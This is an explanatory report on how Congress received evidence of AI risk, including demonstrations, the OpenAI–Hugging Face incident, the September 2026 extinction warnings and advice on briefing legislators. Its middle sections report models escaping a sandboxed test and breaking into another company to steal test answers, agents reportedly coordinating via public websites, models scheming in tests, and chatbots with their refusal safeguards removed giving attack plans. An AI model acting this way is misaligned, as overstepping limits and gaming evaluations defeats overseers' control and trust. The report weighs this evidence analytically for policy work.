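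ControlAI says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages urging American officials to support a ban on superintelligence. If all of them went to Congress, each voting member would have received an average of more than 360, about seven times the Foundation's figure of 50. ControlAI does not separate personal messages from prepared ones or report how many officials changed position, so the total shows how much campaigning took place but not whether it had an effect.

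Its British campaign generated more than 10,000 emails from constituents, and lgonza and a co-author credit those emails with five to ten signatures, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Some politicians may also have agreed to a briefing because constituents wrote, which this count would miss. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that 50 emails will win over a typical office on this subject.

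Williams also worried about "crying wolf". If voters write urgently now and nothing happens, offices may ignore them when the danger is closer. He proposed that letters explain the possible harms without saying when they might happen. Such letters are honest, but they give a busy office no reason to act this year.

### Whether representation should favour present harm

An office that waits to hear from constituents will usually hear about a danger only after it has hurt someone. Even then, the harm can take years to come to light. On the day of the hearing, Klobuchar mentioned a girl who had died in 2023 and whose parents learned of her chatbot conversations only in 2025. A catastrophe that has never happened has no victims who can testify, and the people who would suffer most may not have been born.

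The usual reply is that members are elected to act for the people they represent. If staff set aside a grieving parent to work on a forecast they consider more important, they would be putting their own priorities ahead of the voters'. Constituents also act as a check on experts, whose careers or companies may depend on a particular danger. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who follows constituents' wishes, from a trustee, who uses independent judgement on their behalf. A trustee may act on a forecast that no voter has raised, but still has to defend the choice at the next election.

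This reply justifies answering the parents first, but not ignoring every concern that lacks a victim, and Congress did not apply it that strictly. At the hearing, Prinstein also warned that AI chatbots in toys for infants and toddlers "could have disastrous consequences" for their development. This was a prediction, and he named no injured child. Eleven months later, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the toy safety bill. The warning concerned small children, whom every office thinks about, and regulators already check toys for other dangers. The familiarity of the subject seems to have mattered more than whether the harm had already happened, although protecting toddlers is an unusually easy vote.

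The remedies can overlap as well. Because of the messages on her son's phone, Doe asked Congress to require safety testing and third-party certification before companies release AI products to children. The Center for AI Policy had been asking for nearly the same thing, compulsory audits by private firms, to prevent catastrophe.

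## Demonstrations and real incidents shown to Congress

People who warn about terrorism or loss of control have no witness like Garcia, so some have brought working AI systems to Capitol Hill instead. Since July 2026 they have also had a real incident to describe. Such evidence can support a claim that something can happen, has happened, or will happen often. Members and staff have sometimes taken evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

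### An exhibition in a House office building

On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group that had brought its own safety bill to Congress, held an exhibition in the Rayburn House Office Building where researchers from 14 universities gave live demonstrations. According to the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and many congressional staffers tried tools that designed new viruses, produced fake audio and misrepresented drone deployments. Green-Lowe, who ran the group, was confident the event would help persuade Congress to legislate.

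The press release quotes only Green-Lowe, so it doesn't show what the visitors concluded. Foster has since led a push for a House select committee on AI, but he attributes it to what his constituents tell him, and a member who goes to an AI exhibition was probably already interested.

The exhibits showed that the tools existed and worked in the room. That falls short of showing harm, because a virus designed on a screen still has to be made in a laboratory, where most beginners fail even with AI's help. The organisers later described the exhibits in more alarming terms. A page on the Center for AI Policy's website says visitors saw how AI can "design bioweapons" and "seize control of armed drones". Both descriptions may be accurate, because the press release may have listed only some of the exhibits. But a staffer who read only the later page would see a much stronger claim.

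### Models without their safeguards

On 22 April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee hosted a closed briefing by researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a University of Nebraska at Omaha centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security. They brought "abliterated" models, in which someone has disabled the mechanism that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026) describes a comparison that the researchers gave to reporters. They had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

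Members then typed their own questions. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said afterwards that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. August Pfluger of Texas called the experience very scary and wanted guardrails.

The comparison is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot's refusal depends on safeguards that people can remove. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody compared the answers with what a search engine would find. The published accounts don't mention anyone checking whether the answers were right. Quick answers about a nuclear bomb would also help little if the main obstacle is getting the uranium.

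Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, was struck by how easy the tools were to get, which he said "increases the probability that the wrong person gets their hands on this". A model that is easier to download is indeed more likely to reach someone dangerous, but the briefing gave him no way to judge how much more likely, or what such a person would manage to do with it.

The committee invited the researchers back for an all-day exhibition on 1 September, and this time NCITE (2026) recorded a staffer's reaction. Three congressional aides gathered around a laptop, and one asked an abliterated chatbot how to carry out a terrorist attack. The chatbot gave a plan, and when the aide asked, "Should I do this?", it said they should. An aide to a Louisiana member called it "a real wake-up call". Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said that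 no briefing paper could replace typing the question oneself.

Allende's department pays for the research, and NCITE was describing its own event, so both had reason to emphasise how impressed the visitors were. The chatbot's advice is also weak evidence, because the researchers had picked a model that doesn't refuse, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently when asked again. The visitors did learn that such models exist and are free. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, had not heard of them before.

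NCITE counted no abliterated models in 2023 and more than 5,000 by September 2026. The count doesn't show how many people use these models to plan violence, and an attacker needs only one. Nickel's article mentions three cases of actual or alleged misuse, all involving mainstream models. The suspect in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT, hackers backed by Beijing tried to use Anthropic's Claude, and groups linked to Russia used leading models to spread disinformation.

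### Two companies brief committee staff

The day after the April briefing, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave the Homeland Security Committee's staff classified briefings on new models that are very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported the briefings on 28 April. Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model from public release because of this ability, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages.

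An aide called the briefings "proactive engagement" on what the models meant for critical infrastructure. Garbarino said such meetings help ensure Congress is "asking the right questions". Neither said what evidence the companies had shown or whether staff found it convincing.

Anthropic's public announcement of Mythos had already made an impression on members. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) recounts a House Oversight subcommittee discussion on 16 April where the announcement came up. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Ambrose works, did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. According to LawAI, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announcement had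 motivated her to support an AI bill with Obernolte.

A company's account of its own model seems to have influenced a member of Congress. Holding back a product, like adopting stricter safeguards as companies did in 2025, is more persuasive than testimony. The account is still a claim about what the model can do, and it does not show how often criminals will get hold of something similar.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

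On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. For the test, it had made the models less likely to refuse and left off safeguards that it uses in its public products.

The test ran in an isolated environment with one restricted outside connection, for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that connection and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other flaws, and took the answers from a live database. Hugging Face detected and stopped them. It had announced the previous week that an AI agent had attacked it, before anyone said publicly whose agent it was.

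Members of Congress learned of the incident secondhand, from the companies and the press, and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees. The incident was not staged, and the victim and the company responsible agree on the main facts. That is enough for a legislative office to accept that AI models have, at least once, left a test environment and broken into another company.

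It is less clear whether the incident was a loss of control. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, and it was able to switch the prototype off afterwards. But the models ignored the limits of the test to achieve what OpenAI called "a rather narrow testing goal", which is close to what people who worry about loss of control have long predicted. A member could safely say that OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company in order to cheat. Representative Ted Lieu's office used the phrase "went rogue", which suggests that the models had turned against their developer, and OpenAI's account doesn't support that.

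### From "it can happen" to "it will happen often"

One example is enough to prove that something is possible. A demonstration doesn't provide the numbers needed to estimate how often that thing will happen, which are how many opportunities there are and how many of them end in harm.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a country seriously consider a terrorist attack each year, that one in ten of them uses an abliterated model, and that the model raises each user's chance of carrying out an attack by one percentage point. On average, the models then cause one extra attack a year. If only 100 people consider an attack and the model adds a tenth of a percentage point, the models cause one extra attack a century. These figures are invented, but Garbarino would have received the same answer on the laptop in either case.

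The Hugging Face incident has a similar gap, because OpenAI's disclosure doesn't include how many tests it had run. One break-in in 100 comparable tests would be alarming, and a different sort of problem from one in 100,000. The disclosure does suggest that smaller failures were not unique. In a later update, OpenAI said the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

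These cases support the claim that models have escaped their limits more than once. They don't show how often this will happen in the future, because the models are becoming more capable while OpenAI says it is tightening its controls. OpenAI expects attacks by AI agents to become more common, and staff should judge that as a forecast.

A rule that developers must be able to shut down their own systems makes sense even if escapes are rare, but a ban on sharing models openly would need much better evidence of how often people misuse them.

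### Selection, secrecy and self-interest

People who stage demonstrations naturally choose to show what works. The April briefing was less open to this objection than the 2025 exhibition may have been, because members made up questions on the spot and the researchers could not rehearse them. The researchers did choose the models, though, and the public accounts don't include any bad answers. Staff can ask presenters how often the demonstration fails. Casagrande volunteered this kind of information in 2023, when he told senators that the models often made mistakes.

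Closed briefings are harder to fix. Outsiders know about the April session mainly from what members told reporters afterwards. The organisers had good reason to conceal the names of the models, since a list would help an attacker decide what to download, but without the names another laboratory can't repeat the demonstration. Committees can reduce the problem. NCITE has published a brief explaining how the models differ, and in June the House Homeland Security Committee held an open hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The committee (2026) reported that witnesses said AI had made sophisticated attacks easier, and that state and local governments needed better basic security. Critics can read and answer public testimony. A committee could also ask the Government Accountability Office to examine what it saw in private and report on how reliable it was.

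Companies have reason to present their models as both powerful and under control. OpenAI said in its later technical report on the incident that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the models' behaviour as unsafe, a finding that favours OpenAI because it sells those products. Hugging Face, by contrast, depends on people sharing models openly, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no company working in secret would solve AI safety.

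Even so, the basic account is credible, because it embarrassed OpenAI, and Hugging Face could have contradicted it. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to check its findings. METR and Redwood planned to publish the terms of their engagement along with their results, which should help staff judge how independent the check was.

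### The bills that followed

House members introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Obernolte, Trahan and four others sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties of developers | Keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and report serious incidents | Publish how they manage risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents |
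| Who could order emergency restrictions | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| How a company could object | Ask the department to reconsider; no answer within five days counts as a refusal; then go to court | A fast hearing at which the government must justify the order; then go to court |
| Highest daily penalty for defying an order | $20 million | $10 million |

The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), calls the danger "no longer theoretical" and cites the break-in. In the other bill's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

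The incident inspired neither bill, however. Lieu, Obernolte, Trahan and Warner all used it to argue for measures they already wanted. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released on 4 June. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident* (2026) reports that Warner had also proposed government testing of powerful models before the disclosure, and then cited the break-in as proof that it was needed.

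The incident also fits the Kill Switch Act poorly. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside a structured test. It also covers companies based on the systems they offer to others, and OpenAI had never released the prototype. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out both gaps. A government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the models escaped, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, was commercial. But a staffer who defends the bill by citing Hugging Face should expect these objections. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is closer to Houchin's complaint, although one of the act's sponsors, Subramanyam, later wanted to add rules on containing models.

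Neither bill has become law. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate Republican whip John Barrasso said he saw no proposal ready for a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves.

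Josh Hawley sought more evidence about the incident by sending OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and planning a subcommittee investigation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus*).

By late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted to pass it before the new Congress began in January. The FRONTIER Act's main obstacle was a clause that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later no new bill text had followed.

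## The extinction warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his claim that executives who sound sensible in the press express the same fear in private.

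Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. In a longer excerpt of his reply that NDTV printed, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, thought extinction could come in the next few years, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

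These statements are easy to mix up. Coxon's deadline was about four years away at most, and Hubinger's was ten years away. A memo saying that Anthropic's head of alignment science sees a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030 would attach Hubinger's probability to Coxon's date. It would probably also leave out Hubinger's view that today's models pose little danger.

### Why this resignation reached Congress

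Other researchers had resigned with public warnings before. Fortune (2026) compared how many people saw their posts.

| Researcher | Company and date | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | The company was putting products ahead of safety | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | More than 100 million within days |

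Fortune called Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and concluded that the warning's reach had changed more than its argument. But Leike criticized one company's priorities, while Coxon named a date and said that everyone might die. Coxon also had the support of senior colleagues still at the company. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger endorsed it.

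The post's timing also helped. LaCasse attributes Congress's interest in AI that autumn to the summer's cyber incidents and fear that developers were losing control of their models. No one knows how members would have received the same post in June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

### How members responded

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, told Solender that Congress should "act with urgency". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Mark Kelly, the Arizona senator who had taken on Wagstaff as an AI adviser in 2023, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously". The Democratic senators Patty Murray and Chris Murphy called for new rules. Courtney Rozen of Reuters judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings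 from AI companies' staff, because it included lawmakers who seldom speak forcefully in debates about AI.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea that Ted Lieu had also raised privately with House Democratic leaders. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, posted a five-step plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

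Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu, was more cautious. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Yet his bill would let the government order a company to restrict its AI systems in an emergency.

Two senators went further than posting on X that week and wrote formal letters, both about incidents. Josh Hawley asked OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face break-in. Richard Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to communicate and coordinate. A company can answer such questions with logs and dates, and the senators could ask them without deciding how likely extinction was.

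A Democrat who is the ranking member (the most senior minority member) of a committee rejected Coxon's warning in an anonymous comment to Solender. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said, adding that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The remark is valuable because Wasil and García Martínez both found that politicians are too polite to say this to a visitor. But it is one person's view, and because the lawmaker is anonymous, outsiders can't find out which earlier visitors the lawmaker had in mind or what they had predicted.

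The ranking member, whose office disbelieved Coxon, nonetheless supported one of the week's main proposals, a select committee on AI. The lawmaker thought "it would be a waste" for their own staff to learn the subject in depth when such a panel could do the work. Some other members privately disliked the idea because the panel might take over subjects that belonged to their committees.

Speakers can use the word "extinction" without losing credibility, as the signatures on ControlAI's British statement show. Coxon's sentence, like that statement, was about what other people believed, but it included a deadline, which made it easier to dismiss.

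### What Coxon's position could show

Coxon's most quoted claim, about his colleagues' beliefs, is well supported. Two of them confirmed it under their own names within a day or so. Hubinger also admitted that his employer had no plan for the problem it was founded to solve. A staffer could safely tell a member that some of the people building advanced AI sincerely fear it will kill everyone. It is less clear how many share that fear, because those who disagreed had little reason to speak up.

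Their beliefs are also some evidence of danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the leading companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. People who see this progress first may have good reason to worry before others do.

However, these witnesses are not independent of one another. They work or worked at the same company, read the same internal research, and in some cases chose the job because they already feared the technology. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good forecasts, as the virologists' predictions for the 2025 laboratory trial showed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away at OpenAI. That is a single secondhand memory,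 but staff should ask about this kind of record.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, although the headline of *Scoop* (2026), an interview published the day after he resigned, called him a whistleblower. He expected that Anthropic might do so, because companies under pressure to race have to "cut corners". This is a reasonable prediction, but someone who had never worked at Anthropic could have made it.

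Staff have no way to test Hubinger's figure of 10 percent. Humanity would probably survive to 2036 whether the risk was 10 percent or 1 percent, so its survival wouldn't show which figure was right. Staff could learn more by asking about the steps that lead to the danger. Hubinger wrote that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. A committee could ask the company what it had expected, what it measured, and whether outsiders could see the data. It could ask the same about Coxon's remark that models now know when someone is testing them, which he called a daily fact of the work.

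A reporter who covers AI for Fortune (2026) complained that the post left people anxious and unsure what to do next. Coxon did suggest that preventing a global race might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But such a ban needs international agreement and a way to check compliance, and a legislative assistant can't put either into one member's bill.

### Who gains from a warning

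Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so even a small grant might have been worth a lot. He told Axios that because he left without the shares, he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his shares in OpenAI.

The sacrifice makes it unlikely that he was advertising for Anthropic. His OpenAI shares don't change this much, since a ban on improving models would presumably make them less valuable. He may have had other motives, but the sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. It has no bearing on whether he was right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

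Many Republicans distrusted the warnings anyway. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Raw Story that he saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", which he believed wanted rules to protect them from new competitors (*'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings*, 2026). Rick Scott of Florida said businesses used to ask him for regulation when he was governor, and he took it to mean they wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina asked whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

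Some people who were suspicious of the companies did not dismiss the danger. Cruz was writing a bill on catastrophic risks at the time. Budd wanted companies to put their engineering effort into safety but opposed slowing down because China would not. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the episode "an op" but still argued that people should take the concerns seriously.

Writers on the left made a similar charge. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) pointed to how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money and suggested that a slowdown might suit the companies financially. Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and suggesting that the largest companies be allowed to coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen called this a move towards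 a cartel. Their objection is serious because companies that agree to slow down together can also spend less and avoid undercutting one another. Antitrust law normally forbids such agreements whatever the companies' reasons.

*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also given $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Half of the money arrived in late July, before Coxon resigned. Leading the Future, a rival fund linked to OpenAI, helped defeat one of the candidates Anthropic's side supported, so the industry had no single interest that the warnings could serve.

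Staff can learn more from how the companies respond to proposed rules than from their spending. In October two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to the Trump administration about a draft framework from May. According to Li Dan, who covered the letter in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn, the draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The senators cited press reports that the administration made the scheme voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. If the reports are right, the companies resisted a rule that would have been hard for a small company to meet, so they did not simply want regulation to keep out competitors. The reports also suggest that a company's public alarm is a poor guide to which rules it will accept. Staff can compare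 what a company says about the danger with its comments on a draft.

In October Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei criticising an "alarmist approach" and remarks he called "panic-inducing", as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. Li adds that Moreno saw a contradiction in a company that invites ordinary Americans to buy its shares while warning that its technology might end humanity. A company can hold both positions honestly if it thinks that others would build the technology less carefully. But that belief is also convenient for the company, and a member who repeats its warning should expect to be asked about this.

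### An hour with the senators

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, cited Coxon's post in a letter inviting his colleagues to a private briefing on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the session was to last an hour. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

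Of the three speakers, Hinton had the scientific standing that García Martínez relies on when she briefs British politicians, and Tegmark had spent years advocating greater caution. Only Cotra had examined a recent failure in detail, so hers was the only account senators could check against OpenAI's. Stan (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Their absence kept out salesmanship, but also the people who could have answered questions about unreleased models.

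After the briefing, Tegmark told Fox that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He had spoken at the briefing himself, in favour of a cause he had long promoted. Because it was private, outsiders can't tell whether any senator changed position.

In a letter dated 10 August, Sanders (2026) had already told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they were losing control of their technology. On 23 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). They had announced the plan the week before Coxon resigned, according to Common Dreams (*'This Is an Emergency': Congressional Inaction in Spotlight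 After Existential Warnings*, 2026).

### What Congress had done by December

None of the proposals from that week had become law by early December 2026. Work on most of the bills had begun before Coxon resigned, including Lieu and Moran's, which was still in committee in late November. Cruz was working on his bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

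On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who thought the Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which is much narrower than extinction. Agreement looked further away four days later, when Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the negotiations would let the industry police itself, while OpenAI was the most supportive.

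The calendar and the House leadership explain much of the delay. When Coxon resigned, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a bill about data centres, and he told CNN that he wanted a "partnership" with AI companies. Dozens of members were alarmed, but they could not force a vote on anything Johnson did not schedule.

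In September several Democrats were treating AI as a task for 2027. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that it should be among the party's top priorities in the next Congress. After the Democrats' victory in November, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for that Congress (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). That ban would be narrower than the bill he had introduced with Sanders. Sanders still wanted the full ban, and called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, December 2026).

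If Congress acts in 2027, the election will probably be a bigger reason than Coxon's post. House Democrats needed a majority to create a select committee, and in September their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether he wanted the committee. The September warnings may still have made AI a higher priority for the new majority. But the summer's incidents pushed in the same direction, and Lieu and Sanders had begun their campaigns before Coxon's post.

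### Whether plain alarm helped

Coxon got dozens of members talking about extinction in three days, including some who rarely spoke about AI. The hundreds of private meetings that Wasil and Green-Lowe's group held had drawn much less attention. Honesty is another good reason to mention extinction. If senior researchers believe that their work might kill everyone, a briefing that mentions only "global security risks" hides what they fear most from legislators. Coxon accused executives of doing this, and Wasil came to regret having done something similar.

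The attention also came when offices could do little with it. Wimbish and Dayen called mass panic "the most hostile setting for sound public policy" and argued that the government could use existing laws instead. A staffer whose member suddenly wants a bill will use whatever text is available. AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending staff their comments on the draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, which the public had not seen. Chris Lehane of OpenAI urged Congress to favour "meaningful action over policy perfection" while the opportunity lasted. This advice is sensible if the alternative is no law, but it also helps those who already have wording ready.

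A warning that gives a date can also make later warnings easier to dismiss. The Congress elected in 2028 will still be sitting at the end of 2030. If Coxon's deadline has passed by then without a disaster, any member who doubts the next warning will be able to quote him, even if that warning has better evidence behind it.

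## How practitioners advise newcomers to brief on AI risk

Coxon reached Congress with a single post because it drew more than 100 million views. Most people who worry about AI have to ask a congressional office for a half-hour meeting. Advocates, universities and scientific societies have published advice on how to use that meeting. They agree on most practical steps but disagree about whether a visitor should bring up extinction early, late or not at all.

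### Before the meeting

Boston University's *10 Tips for Working with Congress* (2019) advises visitors to read the legislator's website first and note the member's committees and bills. Wagstaff's search for a Republican co-leader showed how much committee membership matters. In the UK, García Martínez searches Hansard by keyword to see what a parliamentarian has already said about AI. She found that party mattered less than a member's background, though she had expected Labour and Conservative meetings to feel quite different. Relevant background includes knowing some computer science, having worked on environmental problems that need countries to cooperate, or having a child in the technology industry.

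The next step is to rehearse with people who know the institution. In the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, Wasil recommends asking people who have briefed policymakers what they say, what surprised them and which mistakes they made. He also suggests role-playing the meeting with officials the newcomer already knows, asking them to be blunt, and then practising in low-stakes meetings. Friends who already worry about AI are a poor substitute because they won't ask what "alignment" means or who would pay for an audit.

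García Martínez tries out new arguments on staff before she uses them on members. Staff have to pass the message on, so they ask more questions and tell her which parts they didn't follow. Their feedback helps her find out whether an argument is clear, but it is a poor test of whether the argument is persuasive. She warns that staff are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, and people will often admit that an explanation confused them when they would never admit that it failed to convince them.

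Staff can also be wrong about what others will accept, as they were when they predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez now asks how many people gave a piece of feedback, and she wants much more of it before she changes a message she cares deeply about. That rule protected a statement that turned out to work, but it would protect a bad one just as well.

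### During the meeting

The guides differ on when to make the request. AGU's *Meet with Lawmakers Toolkit*, from a society of Earth and space scientists, advises visitors to thank the staffer, state what they want and then explain why it matters. PauseAI has its volunteers explain the problem first, then spend five minutes on the request and ten on questions about the member's views. Asking early suits a familiar subject such as research funding. A staffer who has never heard of loss of control can't judge a request about it, but a listener who hears only about the danger may give up. One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions early on that the member can do something about it.

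García Martínez also advises starting from what the listener already knows, because explanations fail when the speaker skips steps. For example, some AI systems have schemed in tests, meaning that they pursued a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. A listener who thinks a machine would have to be conscious or evil to do this will reject the claim, so the speaker has to address that assumption first. Another parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks. In such cases she asks something like whether boards always prevent harm, and finds that most people then see the problem themselves.

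One of her standard arguments compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. She warns that the conversation can get stuck on bridges. A well-informed staffer may also point out that engineers know how to test whether a bridge will hold, whereas there is no agreed test for whether people could lose control of an AI system.

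Practitioners advise visitors to say what they are unsure of and what lies outside their competence. In García Martínez's experience, members meet so many people trying to influence them that a confident manner tends to make them suspicious. If an AI researcher is asked whether a licensing law would survive in court, replying "I don't know, but I can find someone who does" does little harm and gives the researcher a reason to write again, while a guess may end up in the member's memo.

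Oliver and Cairney (2019), in *The dos and don'ts of influencing policy*, found that some guides advise scientists to speak for their whole field, while others advise them to stay within their own expertise to protect their credibility. A newcomer to AI policy has no established reputation to offset a mistake, so the narrower advice is safer.

The request should be something the office can do. Boston University's list includes introducing a bill, organising a hearing, holding a press conference and writing an article. PauseAI suggests that a volunteer with no bill to support ask the member to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it. An office can agree to that and do nothing without the volunteer finding out. Asking the member to put a question to a witness would be a better fallback, because anyone can check whether the member asked it.

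García Martínez also recommends deciding in advance which parts of a proposal matter. Her example is carbon pricing, where a campaigner who thinks either a tax or a trading scheme would work can let the legislator choose. A campaigner for AI audits might likewise compromise on whether private firms or officials carry them out, but not on whether a company may ignore the result.

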